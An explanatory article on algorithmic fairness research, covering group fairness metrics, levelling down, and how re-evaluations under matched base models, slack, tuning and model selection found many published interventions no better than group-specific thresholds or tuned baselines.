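# Published fairness interventions that did not beat simple baselines under fair comparison

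## What fairness interventions do and what a fair comparison requires

A fairness intervention is any change to a predictive model's data, training or decisions that is meant to reduce a measured disparity between groups of people, such as a gap in loan approvals between men and women. Researchers have proposed hundreds of them. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 papers on the subject, and the number published per year rose from 20 in 2017 to 46 in 2018. Most such papers report an improvement over earlier methods. When several research teams later reran the methods on more equal terms, much of the improvement shrank or disappeared against very simple alternatives. What counts as equal terms depends on a handful of definitions.

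### From scores to decisions

The typical model in this literature takes facts about a person and returns a score, such as the estimated probability that a loan applicant will repay. A threshold then turns scores into decisions, so everyone above it gets the loan. Suppose a lender applies one threshold to 100 applicants from each of two groups and later learns which applicants would have repaid, including those it refused. The counts, which are invented, might look like this.

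| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 54 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default and get a loan | 10 | 9 |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 90% | 24/40 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25% | 9/60 = 15% |
| Positive-decision rate | 64/100 = 64% | 33/100 = 33% |
| Accuracy | 84/100 = 84% | 75/100 = 75% |

The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who do, and the positive-decision rate is the share of all applicants who do. The lender treated applicants with the same score alike, but all three rates still differed between the groups, partly because fewer people in group B repay and partly because the score separates B's repayers from its defaulters less accurately.

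*Demographic parity* requires equal positive-decision rates across groups, so the lender misses it by 31 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender with perfect foresight would fail, because it would approve 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. A lender who chose carefully in A and at random in B could pass. They proposed *equalized odds* instead, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Later authors also call this error rate parity. A lender with perfect foresight always satisfies it. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates.

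Even the size of a violation depends on which formula is used. The two groups differ by 30 points in true positive rate and by 10 in false positive rate. Some authors use the larger difference, 30. The equalized odds formula that Hort and colleagues give adds the two, for a total of 40, and a related metric averages them, for 20. Hort and colleagues counted 109 different fairness metrics in use.

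*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy in the group for which the model does worst, here 75 percent. Researchers often divide the groups more finely, by both attribute and true outcome, which makes B's repayers the worst group, at 60 percent. A high average can hide low accuracy in one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average but 60.0 percent on the worst combination of bird and background.

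The lender could close its equalized odds gap by refusing 18 more of A's repayers and 4 more of A's defaulters. It would then approve 60 percent of repayers and 15 percent of defaulters in both groups, so the gap would be zero. Nobody in B would gain anything, overall accuracy would fall from 79.5 to 72.5 percent, and worst-group accuracy would fall from 75 to 70 percent. This is *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group's results worse instead of improving the other group's. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate the danger with cancer screening, where equalising the share of cancers found can mean missing more of them in the better-served group. They also object that researchers usually report only the difference between two groups, which hides the loss, when they should report each group's rate.

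In practice, the two movements tend to occur together. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on census income data, using deeper decision trees than the original. The disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports the same pattern for tabular data generally, with gains for the unprivileged group often accompanied by significant losses for the privileged one.

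### Three places to intervene

*Preprocessing* changes the training data, for example by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome so that the two are no longer linked in the data. *Inprocessing* changes the training procedure, usually by adding a penalty or constraint on disparity to the training objective. *Postprocessing* changes the decisions based on the finished model's scores, without changing the model itself.

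Caton and Haas (2020) point out in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that preprocessing and postprocessing work with unmodified training software, while inprocessing needs access to the training objective but is the only one of the three that can optimise for fairness during training. Postprocessing usually requires the decision-maker to know each person's group when making the decision, and that information may not be available.

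The basic postprocessing method is a *group-specific threshold*, a separate cut-off for each group. If the lender lowers B's cut-off until 36 of its 40 repayers get loans, B matches A's true positive rate of 90 percent and equal opportunity holds. But the lower cut-off also approves more defaulters. If 30 of B's 60 defaulters get loans, B's false positive rate is 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for A. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of error rates, and there may be no useful pair that both groups can reach.

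Hardt and colleagues got round this by randomizing some decisions. They set two cut-offs for a group and give applicants who fall between them the loan with a fixed probability, which also makes mixtures of the two pairs available. The best pair that both groups can reach then depends on the group the score predicts less well. Under exact equalized odds the lender must, in their words, "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group", so exact equality involves some levelling down whenever the score is better for one group than for another.

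### How thresholds became the method to beat

The 2016 paper tested the idea on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a lender who breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers repay. A single race-blind threshold yielded 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. Group-specific thresholds yielded 92.8 percent under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity.

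Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is close to the best possible estimate of each person's probability of repaying, then decisions made by thresholding it are close to the best possible among all decisions that satisfy equalized odds. To the extent that this condition holds, the loss of a fifth of the profit comes from the constraint itself, and no other method that satisfies equalized odds can recover it.

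Within months, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) argued against thresholds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. In their example, with numbers chosen here for convenience, group membership matches the outcome 90 percent of the time and one other feature matches it 80 percent of the time. A classifier trained only to minimize errors will use group membership and ignore the feature. Everyone in a group then gets the same output, so a later correction can satisfy equalized odds only by no longer distinguishing between people and being wrong half the time. Deciding by the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds exactly and be right 80 percent of the time. They concluded that fairness has to be part of training.

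The example is sound, but it relies on a model that outputs only yes or no. A good probability score would have kept the feature's information, and thresholds could have recovered it. Woodworth and colleagues also gave examples in which restricting the type of model makes the score itself drop the feature. Those are harder to dismiss, though how often real data resemble them is an empirical question.

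In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) introduced an inprocessing method that many others have since used as a reference point. It trains a sequence of models, shifting the penalties after each round towards the fairness constraints that the models violate, and ends with a random mixture of those models. They reported that on four datasets it "generally dominated or matched the baselines", which included thresholds. Hort and colleagues found far more papers using inprocessing (212) than postprocessing (56). Of the 184 inprocessing papers whose comparisons they tabulated, only 51 included any postprocessing method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote that researchers had widely assumed postprocessing to be sub-optimal, perhaps because it is so simple. Their tests on census data contradicted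 this assumption.

### Why two numbers do not give a ranking

Suppose one method is 82 percent accurate with a gap of 10 points, and a second is 79 percent accurate with a gap of 3. Which is better depends on how much accuracy someone is willing to give up to reduce the gap by a point. A third method, 78 percent accurate with a gap of 5, is worse than the second on both measures. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of results left after removing every result for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

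Many methods come with a dial that moves them along such a frontier. The dial sets the *slack*, the largest disparity the method may leave. For equalized odds with slack *r*, the condition is

P(loan | group *a*, outcome *y*) − P(loan | group *b*, outcome *y*) ≤ *r*

for every ordered pair of groups and for both outcomes, repaying and defaulting. Zero slack means exact equality. With *r* = 0.05 the rates may differ by five points, and in the lender's original table the smallest slack that fits is 0.30.

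### Four conditions for a fair comparison

The baseline for any intervention is *ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fits a model to minimise average error with no fairness term. Both require choosing *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate or the number of trees. Good practice is to fit models with many settings on a training set, choose among them on a separate validation set, and use a third portion, the test set, only for the final measurement. Accuracy on the training set is no guide, since a large network can fit that data perfectly. The bird model above, for example, had at least 99.9 percent training accuracy even in its worst group. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an analysis of published fairness methods in computer vision which found that none had used held-out data to determine error rates.

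Differences between methods can also come from chance, because training and data-splitting involve random choices. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and repeating a run with other seeds shows how much of a difference is luck. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) uses ten seeds. Chance affects small groups most. With only 40 repayers in group B, sampling alone would typically move its true positive rate by about eight points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits of small subgroups often flag gaps that are essentially noise.

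A fair comparison requires four things to be equal, the first of which is the *base model*. An intervention built on gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together, usually strong on tabular data) may beat thresholds applied to logistic regression only because the trees predict better. Cruz and Hardt list this mismatch as one of two common errors in earlier comparisons with postprocessing.

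Their other common error is unequal *slack*. Agarwal and colleagues ran their own method at many slack levels, from 0.001 to 0.1, but ran thresholds only at exact equality, so they compared a curve with a single point. They noted that thresholds sometimes made more errors even where both methods' disparities were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but their method still had some leeway that thresholds lacked. A fair comparison has to match the disparities measured in the results, because methods with the same slack setting can produce different disparities. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for standard information sheets on mitigation methods, warns that in one toolkit the gap between two groups can reach twice the number the user enters. This is probably because the constraint in Agarwal and colleagues' method keeps each group close to the overall average, and two groups can be on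 opposite sides of it.

The third condition is an equal *tuning budget*, meaning that each method gets the same number of hyperparameter settings or the same computing time. In the bird experiment, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent with standard settings, 21.3 percent with a strong penalty on large model weights, and 6.7 percent when training stopped early, though its average accuracy never fell below 93 percent. The training method that Sagawa and colleagues were testing reached 86.0 percent worst-group accuracy with early stopping. It leads by 79 points if both methods must stop early, and by 26 points if each gets the best of the three settings. A less effective method could lead only because of the choice of settings. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) lists arbitrary optimisers and insufficiently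 trained baselines among the usual faults of the literature.

Finally, a fair comparison depends on the *rule for choosing the final model*. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. If the baseline's version is instead chosen for the best average accuracy, the intervention can win through selection alone. Tan and colleagues use a stricter procedure. Their baseline is the ordinary model whose group accuracies are closest to the best seen for each group. For each intervention, they look for models that beat this baseline for both groups and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. If there are none, they accept a model that helps one group at the other's expense. This procedure applies different rules to the baseline and the interventions,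 but it stops levelling down from passing as success.

The simple baselines in the re-evaluations include group-specific thresholds and carefully tuned ordinary training. Another is data balancing, which evens out the groups by dropping, repeating or reweighting examples and then trains as usual. Random label replacement overwrites a random share of a model's decisions. This shrinks gaps between groups by discarding information, so a useful intervention should lose less accuracy for the same reduction. For large pretrained models, the baseline can be a plain prompt with no fairness training, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the person in a photo has wavy hair. Papers proposing new methods have seldom used the crudest baselines. Among 308 papers that made some comparison, Hort and colleagues found 254 that used the untreated model as a baseline, 13 that used a random baseline, and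 four that used a classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

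## The first large comparison and the errors found in its code

Before 2018, researchers who proposed a fairness intervention usually prepared the data in their own way and reported one or two measures, so results from different papers were hard to compare. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues built a shared test bed for *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), which they presented at the FAT* conference in 2019. The test bed used the same prepared data, the same training and test sets, and the same measures for every method. Later in 2019, another team read the code and found several errors, two of which favoured the interventions.

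### What the study compared

Friedler and colleagues tested four interventions. Feldman and colleagues' preprocessing method shifts the values of each attribute until its distribution looks the same in every group, then trains an ordinary classifier on the altered data. The other three change the training process. Kamishima and colleagues add a fairness penalty to logistic regression. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between group membership and the model's output. Calders and Verwer train a separate naive Bayes model for each group, then adjust the probabilities to bring the groups' positive-decision rates closer together. The baselines were logistic regression, a decision tree, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, all without a fairness component. The study did not test postprocessing methods such as group-specific thresholds.

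The team divided each dataset at random ten times, training on two thirds of the records and testing on the remaining third.

| Dataset | Records used | Outcome to predict | People in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion of firefighters after an exam | about 39 |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | about 333 |
| ProPublica, violent crime | 4,010 | Rearrest for a violent crime within two years | about 1,337 |
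| ProPublica, any crime | 6,167 | Rearrest within two years | about 2,056 |
| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 in the 1994 US census | about 10,054 |

Friedler and colleagues mainly measured fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which is the positive-decision rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity, and the lender in the earlier example would score 33/64, or 0.52. They also computed group differences in accuracy, in error rates and in how often positive and negative predictions were correct. Many of these measures rose and fell together, and they advised against inventing more.

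No intervention was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets. The results of a single method also varied widely between random splits, which the team believed nobody had reported before. They concluded that fairness interventions "might be more brittle than previously thought" and recommended reporting results over a moderate number of splits.

Some of that variation is unavoidable. In a Ricci test set, a single person's prediction changes accuracy by 2.6 points. On German credit, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75 percent of the time would typically be off by 2.4 points because of who happens to be in the test set. The corresponding figure for Adult is only about 0.4 points. Even on Adult, though, the disparate impact ratio of Zafar's method varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought the method might be a less desirable choice, although it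 offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between men and women.

### What the code did

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, inspected the study's public code. The most serious fault they found was that it tried many values of each intervention's main parameter on the test set and kept whichever did best there. This parameter controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and Friedler and colleagues tried 11 values for Calders and Verwer's method, 21 for Feldman's, 10 for Zafar's and a range from 0 to 300 for Kamishima's. Choosing values on the test set favours the interventions over a baseline with only one try, because each extra try is another chance at a lucky result.

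The advantage is clearest in Feldman's method. With its parameter set to zero, the method leaves the data unchanged, so the result is the ordinary classifier. When the code searched for the parameter value with the highest test accuracy, the intervention could therefore do no worse than its own baseline, apart from randomness in training, and any value that scored higher by chance would put it ahead. Variants that ran at the default value do not have this fault.

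The code also ran the ordinary classifiers with their software's default settings. This again favours the interventions, because defaults that suit one dataset may suit another badly. Methods with their own training procedure benefit most. Feldman's method benefits less because it passes its altered data to the same untuned classifiers.

An untuned baseline can be much less fair, as well as less accurate, than a tuned one. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) trained 10,000 configurations of five learning algorithms on each of three datasets and found a large spread in fairness at every level of predictive performance. A baseline at its default settings is only one point in that spread. When they searched for settings using both fairness and performance, instead of performance alone, the models they found were on average 111 percent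 fairer and performed 6 percent worse, with no extra training.

The remaining faults do not clearly favour either side. The code kept numeric features on their original scales. This does not affect a decision tree, which only compares each value with a cut-off, but it can make support vector machines and regularized linear models perform much worse. That puts the ordinary logistic regression at a disadvantage. It does the same to Kamishima's method, which is a logistic regression with an extra penalty, and to Feldman's method when it is used with a scale-sensitive classifier.

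The code dropped every record with a missing value, which removed 2,399 people from Adult. All methods lost the same people, so the comparison between them was still fair, but its results apply only to people with complete records. Those people are not a random sample, since non-white people in Adult are four times as likely as white people to have no recorded native country. The code also handled missing values before it split the data. Deleting rows at that stage leaks no information from the test set into the training set, but anyone who extended the code to fill the gaps with averages could easily have introduced a leak.

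Finally, the code did not fix the random seed for splitting the data. All methods within a run still shared the same splits, so none gained an advantage. But outsiders could not recreate those splits, and Schelter and colleagues could not directly reproduce the published variability. They did see similar variability when they ran their own experiments with default settings.

### How much the faults mattered

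Schelter and colleagues built an evaluation framework, also called FairPrep, that keeps the test data out of the user's reach until the final measurement. Their main experiment with it compared untuned baselines with tuned ones on German credit. They used 70 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing, and repeated everything with 16 random seeds, for 1,344 runs in total. The base models were logistic regression and a decision tree, each run with default settings and again after a search over 12 combinations of settings for the regression and 72 for the tree. They combined these models with Feldman's method at half and full strength, a second preprocessing method, which reweights the training examples, and two postprocessing methods.

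In many cases, tuning the base model raised accuracy and made the fairness results less variable. The size of the reduction in variability is unknown, because Schelter and colleagues showed it in scatter plots and gave no standard deviations. The examples they single out all involve the two preprocessing methods, so the benefit may not extend to postprocessing.

In the abstract of the published 2020 version, Schelter and colleagues wrote that the high variability in earlier studies "is often an artifact" of missing tuning. In the results they wrote only that it "may be". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment covered one dataset of 1,000 people and its logistic regression used stochastic gradient descent, a training procedure that depends heavily on a well-chosen learning rate. Feldman's was also the only intervention it shared with the earlier study. The team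 did not rerun all four original interventions under the corrected procedure, so it is unknown whether any of the original comparisons would have changed.

In 216 runs on the Ricci dataset, feature scaling made no difference to the decision tree but a large difference to logistic regression, which often had an accuracy below 50 percent on unscaled features.

Missing values mattered much less. In 530 runs on Adult, Schelter and colleagues either removed incomplete records, filled each gap with the most common value, or predicted the missing value from the person's other attributes. The models classified the filled-in records more accurately than the complete ones, probably because the filled-in records are easier to classify. Guessing "low income" every time is right for 86 percent of people with incomplete records and 76 percent of the others. Including the incomplete records had no significant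 effect on the disparate impact ratio.

### The arithmetic of choosing the best result

None of these experiments measured the effect of choosing settings on the test set, but a short calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose a method has *n* settings that are all equally good, with true accuracy *μ*, and that each measured accuracy contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. The probability that all *n* errors lie below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, whose average, in standard deviations, is

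m(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the normal density. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, of which this is the case for the largest draw. The best-looking setting will then have an average measured accuracy of *μ* + *σ* m(*n*), although its true accuracy is only *μ*.

| Settings tried | Expected excess of the best, if the noise is one accuracy point |
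|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 21 | 1.89 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A University of Washington table of the same quantities confirms the values for two and ten. An intervention with 50 settings would thus appear to beat an equally good baseline with one setting by 2.25 points. Ten settings give more than two thirds of that advantage, so the 10 to 21 values that Friedler and colleagues tried for three of their interventions were enough to produce most of it.

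In practice, the settings share much of their noise because they are all evaluated on the same test set. Two settings can differ in measured accuracy only because of the people they classify differently. Suppose, for illustration, that any two settings are equally accurate but disagree about 5 percent of people. For a test set of *N* people, the independent part of the noise is then √(0.05/(2*N*)), which is about 0.9 points on German credit and 0.16 on Adult. Choosing the best of 21 settings would add about 1.6 points on German credit and 0.3 on Adult. If some settings are truly worse than others, fewer of them can come out best by chance, and the bias is even smaller. But disparities between groups are noisier than overall accuracy, so the bias can be larger when the setting is chosen for how fair it looks on the test set.

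Choosing the setting on validation data removes this bias. The researchers still pick the setting with the luckiest validation result, but its random error on the test set has no influence on their choice. That error averages zero, so the reported accuracy averages *μ* however many settings they tried.

This does not help an untuned baseline. Suppose an intervention has 50 settings, all with a true accuracy of 76 percent. The baseline's true accuracy is 74 percent at its default setting and 77 percent at its best one. With one point of independent noise, and validation data good enough to find the baseline's best setting, the average results would be as follows.

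| Procedure | Intervention | Baseline | Apparent lead of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention chosen on test data, baseline at default | 78.25 | 74 | 4.25 |
| Intervention chosen on validation data, baseline at default | 76 | 74 | 2 |
| Both chosen on validation data | 76 | 77 | −1 |

Validation data also cannot make up for an unequal search. If the true accuracies of a method's settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the validation set is large enough to rank them correctly, the best of 50 settings is 2.25 points better than average and the best of ten is 1.54 points better. The 0.71-point difference is real, but it comes from trying more settings, and the baseline could have gained it the same way. Even equal computing time may not equalise the number of settings tried. According to Cruz and colleagues, Hyperband, a search procedure that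 abandons weak settings early, can try 128 settings in the time random search takes to try 21.

### A later evaluation by database researchers

A larger comparison by data management researchers appeared in 2021. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) tested 18 variants of 13 interventions, plus three more variants in an appendix, on the Adult, German credit and ProPublica recidivism datasets. They included postprocessing methods, and they too found that no single intervention was best.

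The comparison only partly corrected the earlier study's faults. It ran most interventions at one fixed setting, usually the value suggested in the original paper or code, so there was little tuning that could have produced a good result by chance. But this gave each method only one point, at whatever level of disparity its setting left, so the methods were not compared at equal slack. The logistic regression used as the baseline, and as the base model for preprocessing and postprocessing, stayed mostly at its default settings.

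In a separate experiment, Islam and colleagues paired the preprocessing and postprocessing methods with five kinds of classifier. They chose each classifier's main settings to give the best results without any intervention, then kept those settings when they added one. This favours the baseline, at least for preprocessing, since the best settings for the original data may not suit the altered data. They concluded that users should tune the classifier again after preprocessing.

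They went further than FairPrep in testing incomplete and faulty data. They deliberately corrupted half of the African-American records in the ProPublica training data and a tenth of the others. In one version, they removed values for race and the outcome, then filled them in by standard methods. Most preprocessing and inprocessing methods lost 5 to 10 percent in accuracy across the corrupted versions. Postprocessing lost accuracy mainly in the version with filled-in values, where the loss was 2 to 5 percent.

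Islam and colleagues also repeated Friedler and colleagues' stability test on Adult, using ten random splits with two thirds of the data for training, and reached the opposite conclusion, that most methods had low variance and few outliers. The other datasets gave similar results. This casts doubt on FairPrep's explanation, because Islam and colleagues left their logistic regression mostly untuned and should have seen high variability if missing tuning were the main cause. But the two studies shared only some of their methods, and both teams judged "high" and "low" from charts. Settling the question would require retraining the same models many times.

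Their results also show why crude baselines are useful. About 76 percent of people in Adult have a low income, so a rule that predicts "low income" for everyone is right about 76 percent of the time and treats all groups identically. Three of the 21 variants were clearly less accurate, at 72, 72 and 74 percent. Unlike the rule, those three can identify some high earners, but the rule would rank above them in a table that reported only accuracy and disparity.

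Islam and colleagues concluded that postprocessing balances accuracy and fairness worse than the alternatives, with accuracy 2 to 5 percent lower on average than other methods with the same fairness target. Their results for Hardt and colleagues' method cast doubt on this conclusion. The method targets equalized odds, but on Adult it left gaps between groups of 10 points in true positive rates and 7 in true negative rates, compared with 9 and 8 for plain logistic regression. It also lowered accuracy from 84 to 78 percent. A properly fitted version should bring both gaps close to zero on a dataset of that size, so the most likely explanation is a problem in the implementation or the fitting. As Islam and colleagues describe it, the method also started from the model's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores, so it could not set group-specific thresholds.

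## Group-specific thresholds against other methods on census data

Islam and colleagues found postprocessing less accurate than its rivals, but the version they ran could not set a separate cut-off for each group. Cruz and Hardt tested group-specific thresholds in a 2024 paper for the machine learning conference ICLR. They trained 11,000 models, 10,000 of them on US census data, and found no method that was more accurate than thresholds at the same level of disparity. Hardt co-invented threshold postprocessing and Cruz co-invented FairGBM, one of the rival methods, so each had a stake in a different side of the comparison.

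### Two sources of apparent gains

Cruz and Hardt designed their experiment to correct two errors they had found in earlier comparisons, unequal base models and unequal slack. The base model alone can change accuracy on census data by several percentage points. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the census datasets that Cruz and Hardt later used, and it reported results for ordinary models trained on them. Gradient-boosted trees were 79.7 percent accurate at predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, and logistic regression was 77.1 percent accurate. Thresholds on the regression would therefore start 2.6 points behind an intervention built on the trees. The gap was larger for predicting long commutes, where the trees were 65.0 percent accurate and the regression 57.4 percent.

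Earlier researchers usually ran thresholds only at exact equality because, according to Cruz and Hardt, a simple algorithm for it had existed since 2016, while approximate equality is a harder problem that the popular software packages did not handle.

In an example from Cruz and Hardt's conference talk, a model with no fairness constraint was 80.1 percent accurate, and its error rates differed between groups by up to 44 points. Requiring exactly equal error rates lowered accuracy to 77.6 percent, but allowing a difference of up to five points brought it back to 79.9 percent. A competing method with 79 percent accuracy and a five-point disparity would have looked better than thresholds in the usual comparison, which uses thresholds set for exact equality, even though thresholds allowed the same five-point difference were more accurate.

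The two errors can occur separately. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted trees, both standard base models, for their own method and gave every method access to group membership. The main flaw in their comparison with thresholds was unequal slack.

### Thresholds with slack

Lowering a group's cut-off from the highest score to the lowest traces the ROC curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. The curve runs from (0, 0), where nobody gets a loan, to (1, 1), where everybody does. A lender can also reach any point on the straight line between two points on the curve by randomizing between their cut-offs. The points a lender can reach this way form the group's *ROC hull*.

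Under exact equalized odds, every group must be at the same point, which has to lie where all the hulls overlap. The lender therefore has only two numbers to choose, one false positive rate and one true positive rate. With slack, each group can have its own point, as long as the points are close enough together. Cruz and Hardt wrote this as a linear program, a type of problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear. For each group *s*, the unknowns are its false positive rate FPRₛ and its true positive rate TPRₛ. The program minimises

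c₁ P(default) Σₛ vₛ FPRₛ + c₂ P(repay) Σₛ wₛ (1 − TPRₛ)

where c₁ is the cost of a loan to a defaulter, c₂ is the cost of refusing a repayer, vₛ is group *s*'s share of all defaulters and wₛ is its share of all repayers. Each group's point must lie in its own hull, and neither rate may differ between any two groups by more than the slack, *r*. A hull computed from a finite dataset is a polygon, so "inside the hull" is also a set of linear inequalities. Four groups give eight unknowns, and ordinary solvers usually need only a few seconds.

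A small example with two equally large groups, *a* and *b*, shows the effect of *r*. Half the applicants in each group would repay. The best point for *a* has a false positive rate of 10 percent and a true positive rate of 70 percent, and the best point for *b* has rates of 20 and 60 percent. The upper edge of each hull runs straight from (0, 0) to the group's best point and then straight to (1, 1). Because half of each group repays, a group's accuracy is the average of its true positive and true negative rates, which is 80 percent for *a* and 70 percent for *b*. Without a constraint, overall accuracy is 75 percent and the groups differ by ten points in both error rates.

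At zero slack, both groups must be at the same point. The hull of *b* lies entirely inside the hull of *a*, so the best shared point is *b*'s own, and *a* has to move there. The lender can move *a* by deciding a third of *a*'s applications by lottery, with a 40 percent chance of approval. This lowers accuracy for *a* to 70 percent without benefiting *b*.

With a slack of 0.05, the rates for *b* stay the same and those for *a* move only halfway, to a false positive rate of 15 percent and a true positive rate of 65 percent. This requires deciding a sixth of *a*'s applications by lottery. No other choice does better, because the difference between the true and false positive rates is at most 40 points for *b*, and under the two constraints the difference for *a* can be at most ten points larger.

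| Slack | *a*: false and true positive rates | *b*: false and true positive rates | Accuracy for *a* | Accuracy for *b* | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20%, 60% | 20%, 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 15%, 65% | 20%, 60% | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| No constraint (disparity 0.10) | 10%, 70% | 20%, 60% | 80% | 70% | 75% |

A hypothetical rival method with 71.5 percent accuracy and a disparity of 0.05 would appear to beat thresholds by 1.5 points if the thresholds were allowed no disparity. It would lose by one point if they were allowed the same disparity of 0.05.

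In this example, each point of slack adds half a point of accuracy. On real data, the first few points often add much more than later ones, as in the example from the talk. They can never add less, because mixing the solutions for two levels of slack gives a valid solution for the level halfway between.

Cruz and Hardt released their method as a free software package, error-parity. According to its guide, *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, the slack defaults to zero, so a researcher who doesn't change it will repeat the old error. Like other postprocessing methods, the method also requires each person's group at the time of the decision, which the law may not allow.

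### Unprocessing

Slack can be matched by changing one setting, but matching base models is harder. Many inprocessing methods have their own training procedure, so there may be no obvious ordinary model to which thresholds should be applied for comparison. Cruz and Hardt's solution was to use the rival's own scores, in a procedure they call *unprocessing*:

1. Take the scores that the rival produces after its fairness training.
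2. Choose a threshold for each group that makes the decisions as accurate as possible, with no limit on disparity. This undoes the effect of the fairness constraint on the decisions, as far as thresholds can.
3. Compare the resulting accuracy with that of other models treated in the same way. This shows which model has the better scores.
4. Apply thresholds to the better scores again, this time with the slack set to the rival's own disparity, and compare the result with the rival's original decisions.

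If the rival in the example reaches 74 percent accuracy after unprocessing, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary model, its scores are slightly worse, and thresholds on the ordinary model are the natural candidate to beat it. If it reaches 77 percent, its training has produced better scores. To test whether it also turns those scores into fair decisions efficiently, the lender can apply thresholds to them at a disparity of 0.05 and check whether accuracy exceeds 71.5 percent.

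Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model because ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores. Among people with a score of 0.7, for example, about 70 percent repay, whatever their group. If c₁ is the cost of approving someone who won't repay and c₂ is the cost of refusing someone who would, the expected cost for a person with score *p* is (1 − *p*)c₁ for approval and *p*c₂ for refusal. Approval therefore has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above c₁/(c₁ + c₂), which is the same cut-off for every group. If both errors cost the same, the cut-off is 0.5.

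Unprocessing changes models trained with a fairness constraint much more than it changes ordinary models. On the census income task, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed models from two of the best interventions. These models had much lower disparities than the ordinary ones beforehand, with little or no overlap, but afterwards the two sets clearly overlapped in both accuracy and disparity. The constraint had apparently changed the models' decisions much more than the information in their scores.

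The study also compared individual pairs of models on this task. In one pair, model A was the most accurate ordinary boosted-tree model, and model B was a fairness-trained version with the best average of accuracy and fairness. As first trained, A was more accurate and B had less disparity. After unprocessing, A was still more accurate, and thresholds on A did better than thresholds on B across the range of slack. Three other pairs gave the same result.

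### The census datasets

Ding and colleagues built their datasets to replace Adult, the 1994 income data that more than 300 fairness papers had used. Besides being old, Adult had a $50,000 cut-off that few Black people or women exceeded. It was at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model could therefore be correct for about 89 percent of women by predicting a low income for all of them. A logistic regression was 92.7 percent accurate for women and 85 percent accurate overall, although models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

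Ding and colleagues tested how much the cut-off mattered by rebuilding the dataset from the original survey, which recorded exact incomes, and moving the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. They then applied one preprocessing, one inprocessing and one postprocessing method. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Results on Adult can therefore understate how much accuracy these methods lose when the cut-off is a more typical income.

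The replacement data come from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. Ding and colleagues released the data with a software package called folktables, which defines five prediction tasks. Cruz and Hardt used the 2018 survey for all five.

| Task | What the model predicts | People included | Records used by Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|---|
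| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 with an income of at least $100 | 1.6 million |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1.1 million |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 0.6 million |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 2.3 million |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 1.4 million |

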